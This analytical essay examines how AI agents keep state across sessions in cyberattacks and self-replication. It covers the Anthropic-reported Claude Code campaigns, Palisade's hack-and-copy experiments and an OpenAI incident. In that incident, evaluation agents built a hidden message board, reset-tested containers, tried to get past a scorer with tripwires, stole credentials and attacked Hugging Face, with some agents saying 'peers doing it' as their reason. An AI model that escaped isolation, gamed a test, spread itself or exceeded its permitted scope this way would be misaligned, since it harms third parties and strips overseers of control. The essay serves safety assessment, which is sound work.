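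Anthropic doesn't say whether the operators approved steps mainly to keep control or because Claude wasn't reliable enough to proceed alone. Decisions about what data to keep look mostly like control. Checking whether Claude's findings were real looks more like a necessity, since Anthropic names false findings as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An assessor should treat these two kinds of approval differently, because only the second shows something the AI couldn't yet do reliably.

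### How a false entry spreads

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Such errors can enter the record and mislead later sessions.

Suppose an agent wrongly records on Tuesday that a stolen password opens a company's payroll server. On Wednesday, a new session of the agent reads the entry and plans its work around that server. The login fails, and because the agent has no memory of Tuesday, it may conclude that the company has changed the password and add this to the record. On Thursday, a new operator takes over, reads that the company has apparently noticed the intrusion, and abandons the target. After Tuesday, the agent and the operator both acted sensibly on the information they had, but the project still went wrong because of the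 false entry.

Better storage wouldn't have prevented this. The agent needs some way to check whether the entry is true, or at least to record its evidence. A note that a login succeeded at 3.15 p.m., with the server's response attached, is much more useful than one that says "access confirmed".

Some false entries are easier to catch than others. Anyone can test a password by trying it. A reviewer has to know or find out what has been published to recognise that a supposedly secret document is already public. An entry that wrongly says a system contains nothing useful may never be noticed, because it gives later sessions a reason not to look there again. Anthropic doesn't report errors of this kind, but they would also be the hardest for its investigators to find.

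Anthropic says that Claude's errors required "careful validation of all claimed results", which is also hard to reconcile with the short reviews in its examples. An operator who spent five minutes approving the results of several hours' work could hardly have checked them all, especially when reading a summary that Claude had written.

Some of the checking may have been automatic, since the agents tried stolen credentials to see which systems they gave access to. Operators may also have checked findings outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see them, in which case people did a larger share of the work than the examples suggest. Or the operators may have let many errors through. That would fit the small number of confirmed intrusions, but so would good defences at the target organisations.

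### The earlier "vibe hacking" campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) had already described another campaign that used Claude Code. A criminal whom Anthropic labelled GTG-2002 stole data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking".

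This campaign also kept information outside the model. The criminal wrote standing instructions, including preferred methods and priorities for choosing victims, in a file that Anthropic says gave Claude "persistent context for every interaction". Such a file saves a person from repeating instructions, but it isn't by itself a record of progress. Some record of progress seems to have existed too, because Anthropic says the arrangement let Claude track stolen credentials systematically, and a simulated session summary in the report lists abandoned targets and the current one.

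By Anthropic's account, the clearest difference between GTG-1002 and the vibe hacking operations was how often people intervened. The company said in November that people "were very much still in the loop, directing the operations" in the vibe hacking cases, whereas GTG-1002's operators intervened much less often despite the larger scale.

This contrast is less clear in Anthropic's original account. In August, the company said that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the ransom demands. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic cited the same case as an example of close human direction.

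The descriptions are consistent if the criminal kept giving Claude broad instructions and Claude decided how to carry them out. In that case, an AI did much of the hands-on work in both campaigns while a person set its direction. GTG-1002 mainly added software that sequenced the work between human decisions. This changed who held the state, but calling the earlier campaign "human-directed" and the later one "autonomous" exaggerates the difference.

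### Outside criticism of Anthropic's account

Many security researchers doubted the autonomy claim. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers would get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Ars Technica also questioned the value of automating so much of the work if only a few of the attacks succeeded. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%.

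These objections are reasonable, but most concern how capable or effective the attackers were and have little bearing on who kept the record. Anthropic itself said that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools and that its custom work went into connecting them. Software can keep track of a project over several days even if the tools are old and the project mostly fails.

The criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that defenders can look for in their systems. BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and received no answer. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it attributed the campaign to China and that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the attribution.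 In response, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements.

Private sharing could help defenders, but it doesn't let the public check the 80 to 90% estimate. Published indicators might not be enough either, because an internet address that helps a victim find an intruder doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the intruder's next step. Outsiders would need logs of the prompts, approvals and failures to determine that.

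Anthropic's shorter post first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected pace is too fast for a person typing, so it is good evidence that software was running the loop. It is much weaker evidence that the AI was making good decisions, because a simple script can also send several requests a second.

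### Did people do less in 2026?

By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar arrangements among spies, criminals and political activists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that publicly available attack frameworks reproduce much of the same software. Building the framework had been the most demanding human task in GTG-1002's campaign, so these public versions alone could reduce the work needed to start a new campaign.

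The operators of GTG-10007, one group in that report, could leave some of the work to agents. The operators, who were Chinese-speaking and included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. They saved target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the condition of each operation, so a new session could resume in the middle of a campaign. Some of their agents kept searching for software vulnerabilities and collecting public information while the operators were away, and thirteen collection agents ran on a schedule.

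This goes beyond GTG-1002's apparent nine-to-six routine, but much of the unattended work was easier to run without supervision. Nobody has to approve each public document that an agent downloads. In the vulnerability research, agents could test their ideas on laboratory copies of a product, and a failed test could catch a false finding before a person relied on it. The operators still took part in developing the system, reading its results and carrying out intrusions. Anthropic gives no percentage for the human share, so a direct comparison with GTG-1002 isn't possible.

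Anthropic says that, across the 2026 cases, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they found. It also says that several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a person directed every step. More autonomy made operations faster and cheaper, but not necessarily more harmful.

In November 2026, Google made a stronger claim about a system called exploit_agent, which its threat intelligence team had identified (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the system could find vulnerabilities, develop ways to exploit them and launch attacks without human intervention. It would therefore not need the human approval that GTG-1002's agents needed before attacking.

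"Fully automated" here describes the path from finding a vulnerability to exploiting it. Someone still had to set up the server and connect the models, and the operator appeared to be interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also found scripts for continuing an intrusion after initial entry, but these don't show that an agent ran a whole campaign with them. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google expects human involvement in such operations to fall further, which suggests that people still had a part in them.

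Google's account comes from a company other than Anthropic and makes highly automated attacks more credible in general, though it can't be used to verify the figures for GTG-1002. It also describes a change in who held the running model. The exploit_agent system used several models, some of them on local machines. An AI company can ban an account that calls its servers, but it can't switch off a copy that an attacker runs locally. In this case, Google could find the software and the data stored with it because the operator had left the server exposed to the internet.

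## A self-copying agent launched with one prompt

GTG-1002's agents had to wait whenever a campaign reached a decision reserved for the operators. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, people by contrast wrote one prompt, started an agent and took no further part. The agent's task was to break into another computer and install a working copy of a language model there. In the longest run, the copies went on to do the same to two more computers.

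*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0% to 81%, depending on the model. The experiment is good evidence that agents can copy a model between poorly defended machines, but much weaker evidence that an agent can keep a long project going, because a copy needed almost no knowledge of what earlier copies had done.

### Eight milestones and more than 1,000 runs

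Most runs used a single server with two containers, which are software compartments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other held a web application that the researchers had built with one deliberate weakness. They prompted the agent to gain full control of the target and get a complete copy of the model and its harness running there, without telling it what the weakness was.

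Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. In the first four, the agent breaks in by finding the web application, obtaining login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the target machine. In the other four, it copies the model by finding the model's files on the original machine, moving its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to the target, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success once the copy answered a request, even if the copy did nothing else.

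The team ran more than 1,000 experiments using 22 versions of the prompt, which differed in how they described the exercise and how much detail they gave about what to copy. The main results for four of the models exclude every run in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
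| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% | Qwen3.5-122B's |

Claude and GPT couldn't copy themselves because their developers don't give them access to their own weights. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers simulated replication by having these agents install Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download.

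Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse, so the higher figures are probably the better guide for Qwen. Refusals matter more for GPT-5.4, which a user can reach only through OpenAI. It refused in 46 runs and went ahead in 36, so a person who kept trying would probably have got it to comply.

The samples are also small. The 122B model succeeded in nine of 47 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The smaller Qwen model's lead over it may be due to chance, and the two models used different harnesses.

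The models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely had trouble breaking in. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gained full control of the target in 45 of 47 runs and moved the weights in 20, but never started the model's software. If the test had ended at the break-in, GPT-5 would have scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored 97%, but on the full test they scored 0% and 81%.

### Following the state through one hop

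Air and colleagues call each round of breaking in and copying a hop. For their longest demonstration, they set up four virtual machines, three of which were targets with different weaknesses. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the fourth machine, in Canada, with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

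The copy in the United States starts the second hop, to Finland, with an empty context window and the same prompt that the researchers used in Canada. It has that prompt because the prompt included an instruction to pass itself on. The prompt uses the same name for the target at every hop, and the researchers had set up each machine beforehand so that this name led to the next one.

The American copy therefore doesn't need to know that it is in the United States, that it is second in line, or that Finland comes next. It breaks into the target, obtains new login details, transfers the weights, harness and prompt, and starts the next copy, which doesn't need the login details used to access the American machine.

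Each copy of the agent receives the goal as a short piece of text, along with the files needed to run the model. Almost no record of progress has to be passed on. A real project of this kind would need a list of targets and a note of which came next, but in this experiment the researchers' network settings supplied both.

The length of the chain is also a poor measure of how long an agent can stay on task. Each hop took about 54 minutes on average, so a chain of roughly 190 hops would last a week, yet no copy would have to keep track of anything for much longer than an hour.

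The chain's reliability is also unclear, because Air and colleagues don't report how many attempts the chain took. If each hop succeeded 33% of the time, as the same model did against the first target, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because the targets differed.

In a separate series with the 122B model, the researchers carried some of the state between hops themselves. After a successful run, they saved the target machine exactly as the agent had left it and started the next round from it. The success rate was 9% at the second hop and 6% at the third. This shows that a machine set up by an agent can support another attack. But the researchers started each round from a copy they knew worked, which an unattended chain can't do.

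### Where the handoff failed

Each hop by a Qwen model also included a handoff between two agents. The first broke into the target and then started a second, which did the copying. Air and colleagues split the work to avoid filling the context window, since the second agent could start with an empty one.

More of the 122B model's runs failed around this handoff than anywhere else. The model gained full control of the target in 30 (64%) of the 47 first-hop runs where it didn't refuse. The researchers recorded a second agent starting in only 15 of those 30, and it found the model's files in 12 (26% of the 47). It moved the weights in nine of those 12, and all nine runs ended with a working copy.

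The researchers had already written the second agent's instructions, so for the handoff the first agent only had to fill in a username, a password and the machine's name, then start the second agent. The prompt described this step as "non-negotiable".

When a run failed after the second agent had started, the cause was typically context overflow or a file transfer that timed out. These causes can explain at most six of the 21 runs that gained full control but produced no working copy. The researchers recorded no second agent in the other 15 and don't explain why. The first agent may have run out of context, made a mistake in the launch command, or treated the break-in as the end of the job.

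Air and colleagues distinguish context overflow and timeouts from "capability limits". This distinction is reasonable for testing whether a model has the skill to install a copy of itself. But an assessor studying persistence should count it as a failure when an agent fills its context window before finishing, because the agent has failed to manage its own state. It is harder to tell whether the model or the harness is at fault.

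The handoff wasn't a problem for every model. Qwen3.6-27B started a second agent in 27 of the 28 runs where it gained full control, and all 27 moved the weights. Eleven runs failed at the next step, starting the software that runs the model. Better software might therefore help the two models at different steps.

Claude and GPT didn't need this handoff because their context windows were large enough for one agent to do everything. The gap between 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% for Qwen3.5-122B therefore reflects differences in agent setup as well as ability. Running Claude with two agents, or giving Qwen a larger window, would help separate the two effects.

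### What a copy must contain

A self-copying agent must transfer whatever its copy can't obtain at its destination. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as the model's weights, the application code and the environment in which they run. Those parts are enough to run an agent, but the copy also needs a prompt that specifies its task and, to take over unfinished work, the earlier agent's notes.

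The weights are by far the largest part of the agent. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, while a prompt fits on a page. But a public model's weights are easy to replace. In some of Palisade's runs, most often with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, instead of copying the files from the first machine. The harnesses for the Qwen agents were also public, so the prompt and any notes may be the only parts that exist nowhere else.

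*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, proposes that an agent could copy itself without copying any model weights. It discusses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run on a commercial model. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To copy itself, an agent would upload those files to a server, download the public framework and connect it to a model account. It could also copy its history and to-do list, since even a megabyte of text is about a millionth of the size of a large model's weights.

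TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic researchers have since warned of a similar danger, an "API-based replicator" that would steal people's credentials and use them to run on commercial AI services.

An agent like this is easier to copy than Palisade's, which ran Qwen on the machines it had taken over, but it is also easier to stop, because the company that provides the model can close the account. Running the agent also costs money. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that free hosting or the owner's saved payment details might be enough at first, but that the agent would probably have to raise money eventually.

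People also disagree about what the "self" in self-replication refers to. In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, one reader distinguished a model's weights, its character, a single conversation, and a whole system with its tools and memory. Each could copy itself in a different way. *Persona self replication experiment*, published the following month, copied a character. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o directed the transfer of its persona to an ordinary GPT-4o and then to Llama-3.3-70B, a different company's model. The original reportedly struggled to tell the GPT-4o copy from itself. This is some evidence that a manner of speaking can move between models, but a copy could sound identical and still lack any record of the original's unfinished work.

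Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at installing copies, succeeding in 81% of runs, but the model it installed was Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. A chain that began with Claude would therefore continue with a much weaker agent.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that in Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, spread to eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. It installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them, while GLM-5.2 itself stayed on a separate server. The test devices had a deliberately exposed entry point, and no small model completed the sequence unaided. Michael Bailey, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the "self-replicating" framing was "somewhat of a misnomer", partly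 because Anthropic had split models across several devices.

### Restarting a process and continuing a project

Suppose an agent is cataloguing 10,000 photographs and has finished 4,000 when it copies itself to a second machine. If the copy receives only the original prompt, it starts again at the first photograph, but if it also receives the log, it can start at number 4,001. The copy would run equally well and pass Palisade's test in either case, though it would continue the project only if it had the log.

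Earlier tests of self-replication had the same limitation. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models at Fudan University. They gave each agent authorised access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in. In ten attempts per model, 11 of the 32 copied themselves at least once, and the best did so 70% of the time. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and its agent software were running and the copy responded to a greeting, so a copy could pass without any information about what the original had been doing.

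Pan and colleagues also told one agent to find its own program and prevent anyone from stopping it. The agent set up a background service that immediately restarted the program when the researchers stopped it. This is a real form of persistence and would make the agent harder to shut down. But the software they describe kept the conversation history in a list inside the program and dropped the oldest entries when the list grew too long. Unless something had saved that list to disk, the restarted agent would have had no record of its earlier work.

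The persistence levels in *SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), also lack this distinction. At level 0, nothing outlasts the original program. Level 1 is a hidden background process, and level 2 is a schedule that restarts a program at set times. Higher levels involve burying the program deeper in the machine, down to the hardware. The levels describe how hard a program is to remove, and none requires it to resume unfinished work. An agent could even pass the level 2 task by scheduling a harmless script instead of itself.

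Raizada and colleagues name context retention as an obstacle to persistent self-replication, but their benchmark provides little evidence about it because the models keep no memory between tasks and each task allows only one generation of copies. The agents also don't have to buy their own computing power.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a harsher test, in which an automated process repeatedly scales down an agent's deployed services. This is closer to what an unwanted agent would face, but an agent could keep a service available under such pressure without remembering what the service was for.

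Notes might help an agent copy itself as well as do its other work. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reports that in Anthropic's research, new copies that received records of their predecessors' actions succeeded at 61–84% of tasks, up from 45%. The Bulgarian newspaper doesn't explain what the tasks were or why the result is a range, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. An improvement is plausible, because a record of what failed on one device could spare the next copy from trying it again. Palisade's copies in the four-machine chain received no such record and might have done better with one.

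### Released by a person or acting on its own initiative

Air and colleagues relate their results to two threat models. In the first, a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent, perhaps for crime or espionage. In the second, an agent copies itself on its own initiative. The experiment resembles the first much more closely, because people chose the goal and supplied a running model.

The division of state in that first case is unusual. The person provides a lot at the beginning and nothing afterwards.

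| Item | What the person supplies at launch | What the agent must find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prompt, including the instruction to pass it on | Nothing |
| Record of progress | Nothing | A record of earlier attempts, if the task requires one |
| Access and credentials | Access to the first machine | A way into each new machine |
| Physical materials | None beyond the first computer | None beyond the computers it takes over |
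| Money and compute | The first machine and the cost of running it | More machines with suitable chips |
| Running model | Weights and a harness, already running | Nothing, unless it downloads them again |

The launch is also cheap, since renting a machine for the smaller Qwen models costs $1–2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. GTG-1002's operators had to approve each stage, so arresting them would have stopped the campaign. Arresting the person who prompted a self-copying agent would leave the copies running, and that person might not be able to stop them unless the prompt or harness included a way to recall them.

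An agent acting on its own initiative would have to obtain several of the items in the middle column itself. If it ran on a company's private model, it would need to steal the weights, recreate them or use a different model. It would also need a first machine outside the company's control, and the most capable models may require specialised hardware. An agent running on a model that anyone can download would not need to steal weights, but it would still need somewhere to run. Keeping copies running over the long term is a separate problem, covered under autonomous replication and adaptation.

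Such an agent would also need a reason to copy itself, but Palisade tested only whether it could. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as the measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Pan and colleagues report a case in which they asked an agent to try to keep a system operating and preserve its ongoing processes. The agent read that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version of the system, and it copied that version to another server. The researchers describe this as happening without explicit instructions, but copying was one way of following their request, so the case is weak evidence of a drive to survive.

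In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said cybercriminals using AI agents were a bigger concern than AI running wild on its own. The experiment supports this view to the extent that a person can already supply everything in the middle column. It reveals little about how often an agent would try to get those things itself.

### Easy targets and known addresses

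Even a person who supplied all of that would face harder conditions than Palisade's agents did. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, and none had the defences of a well-run network, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* made a similar point about the planted weaknesses. He added that malware has copied itself for decades, though he knew of no real-world case that used local language models.

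The targets also needed enough chip memory to run the model and enough disk space to store it. Only a small fraction of publicly reachable servers qualify. Smaller models would fit on more servers, and Qwen3.6-27B already needs only one data-centre chip, compared with two for the 122B model.

Moving 119 gigabytes between machines should be noticeable, but Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and those are the places most likely to have the right chips. They estimate that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That comparison assumes a sudden heavy load on expensive chips would attract no more attention than an ordinary break-in.

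Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They didn't test this step, because the prompt named the target and the network settings led to it. The missing record of progress would also start to matter here. For a population of copies to grow, each one must produce more than one working copy on average. At a 33% success rate, each would need more than three attempts on average, and it would have to remember which machines it had already tried. Two copies working from the same prompt could easily choose the same target unless each could read what the other had written down.

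## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack: state on a shared message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI could read what other agents had written down, which Palisade's copies couldn't do. OpenAI had started the agents separately to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated, but they found a server inside the company where they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

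Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the period from the first messages in the spring to the company's response in July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concentrates on the week of the attack. Together, they describe a project that continued for days while the agents working on it came and went.

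### From the first notes in May to the end of the attack

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the server, so they didn't have to break in to leave notes.

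OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. An internal team saw some of the message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and switched to a rebuilt one on 6 July. It told METR that this had erased every message. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

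By 8 July, agents were leaving messages again. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of these called itself PHASEONE10841 and posted a request for ideas late that evening. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main board.

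The agents reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in the package server. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to return private data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours after this first foothold, the agents had administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

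Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face.

### How the group outlasted its members

How long each agent could run depended on the budget OpenAI gave it. METR says many ran for several days, but OpenAI redacted the exact figures. PHASEONE10841 ran for at least a day. About ten hours after its first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent was still handing out work two days later.

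PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research". It compressed a dossier of its findings and unfinished projects, split it into pieces, and posted them to the board. The newcomer learned from the dossier that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected some source code, so it didn't repeat the check. The newcomer later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

This handoff was much like the one between Tuesday's and Wednesday's sessions on the village hall website, except that nobody had designed it. The two agents also overlapped for several hours, so the successor could ask questions, which Wednesday's session can't do.

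A group can keep a project going like this as long as the store outlasts any single agent and new agents keep arriving that can find and understand it. OpenAI unintentionally supplied new agents by launching more on 10 and 11 July. Both the new agents and those already on the board joined the attack very quickly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

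The attack continued after the group lost its main coordinators. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Although activity fell sharply, OpenAI's timeline shows agents entering Hugging Face's private network late that evening and copying its source code early on 13 July. The remaining agents could still use credentials on the board, but the reports don't show how much they relied on notes the coordinators had left.

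The board helped individual agents too. The containers they ran in sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Agents also seem to have started backing up their notes on the board in case of another reset.

### What the agents wrote down

METR counted about 37,000 messages on the board that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 6,700 results. Agents also posted more than 5,000 files, including code that other agents could run. An agent that joined later could therefore get working tools and stolen logins from the board, as well as advice.

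The record soon became hard to read. By the evening of 9 July, the top-level list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes. One agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave replies, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time other agents saw the mailboxes and copied them. Later agents inherited these ways of organising the record along with its contents.

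The agents divided the work by posting assignments, and those that accepted one often passed parts of it on. PHASEONE10841's successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that METR could trace back to this successor. But many agents joined projects without instructions. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour as a reason for joining.

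Agents also posted messages to claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, an agent that METR calls B was responsible for a file on the server. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Another agent, D, had its own copy but hesitated to upload it because only B was supposed to write there. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. This kept the team's work going while B was missing, and B later thanked D for taking over.

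One agent proposed a higher-stakes action, gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Anyone could post under any name, a version of the problem Zhou and colleagues raised about who may write to a shared memory. On 13 July, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

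### The false belief behind the attack

Within hours of the first message, agents on the main board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had got the flag. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. If so, the agents could have passed immediately, but instead spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist, including by attacking Hugging Face.

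This resembles the false password entry in the GTG-1002 example, but on a much larger scale. The hundreds of readers didn't correct the belief because none of them could test it and report back. An agent found out how the scorer worked only by submitting its answer, which ended its run.

Agents did correct other mistakes on the board. When containers began to reset, agents first suspected that they were running out of memory. Others then reported resets without heavy memory use, and the theory lost support. The shared record seems to have worked well for correcting claims that agents could check against their own experience, but poorly for correcting the most important mistake.

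### One experiment across many agents

The agents' attempt to learn about the scorer is also the clearest case of them passing a task from one to another. On 9 July, agent 49903 suggested leaving a small program (METR calls it a tripwire) that would post a message to the board when the scorer read the flag. The agent that set it up would have stopped by then, but the others would still get the message.

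Several agents near the end of their budgets tried the tripwire. Some set off false alarms by touching their own flags and apologised on the board. A few got a real signal, but it usually showed only that something had read the flag. Agent 49903, which had proposed the idea, then decided that the risk to its own task was too high and deleted its tripwire minutes before submitting.

The work lapsed until PHASEONE10841's successor read the early reports. The successor put a series of agents in charge of continuing the research and told them to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, the recruiters found an agent called URI23816B, and other agents sent it suggestions and code. After it submitted its task, its tripwire posted the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Later agents used that text to aim their own tripwires more precisely.

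One agent had the idea, another revived it and a third made it work. No agent could have done this alone, even with a longer memory, because the result could arrive only after the agent that produced it had stopped. An assessor who tested these agents one at a time would have missed this ability.

### Agents that risked their own runs

Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left because those agents had less to lose. On 9 July, one agent urged another, called 53927, to try deliberately triggering a container reset. 53927 agreed and promised to report what happened, but never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded from its silence that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. METR found that 53927's transcript ended right after the experiment.

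That evening, an agent told others to stop a different experiment because the volunteers had all gone quiet. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period for hours before or after, though METR couldn't confirm that the experiment was the cause.

One volunteer still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance to pass. After other agents pressed it to go ahead, it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR couldn't determine how its experiment turned out.

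This looks like altruism, and METR found many agents that explicitly reasoned about helping their "peers". But some volunteers, including that one, believed they had already ruined their own chances because their transcripts showed that they had seen the flag, so giving up their runs was a small sacrifice. The behavior still matters for anyone assessing a group, because tests of whether a single agent tries to keep itself running would miss a group that can keep working after losing some of its members.

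### Who held each item of state

The agents held most of what made the attack a continuing project, while OpenAI held what kept the agents running.

| Item | Holder |
|---|---|
| Goal | OpenAI set each agent's task; the agents chose their shared projects, including the attack |
| Record of progress | The agents, on the message board and in their own context windows |
| Access and credentials | The agents, which posted stolen logins to the board |
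| Physical materials | None needed |
| Money and compute | OpenAI |
| Running model | OpenAI, which also kept launching new agents |

No person chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted the attack, so this differs from misuse like the GTG-1002 campaign. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness in its own target. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

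The agents also relied on OpenAI to keep running. They never had to pay for computing power, copy a model or find a machine to run it on. They took over a customer's workload at the cloud company Modal and used a stolen account at another company, but OpenAI describes these as relays and places to store or stage files. If OpenAI had stopped launching agents, no agents would have been left on the board once the existing ones' budgets expired.

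The countermeasures that could work also depended on how the state was divided. Hugging Face could revoke the stolen logins, and agents posted to the board that their access had stopped working. OpenAI could stop the agents, and it could erase the board because it was on OpenAI's server. But each of these measures removes only part of the project.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI points out that the agents could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't have to keep a hidden program running on the server.

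### Training for persistence

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and didn't intend to release it. The 95% figure doesn't measure the effect of this training, because neither report says how many agents OpenAI started with each model.

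OpenAI concludes that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". Its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and over time they often turned to out-of-bounds methods. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work.

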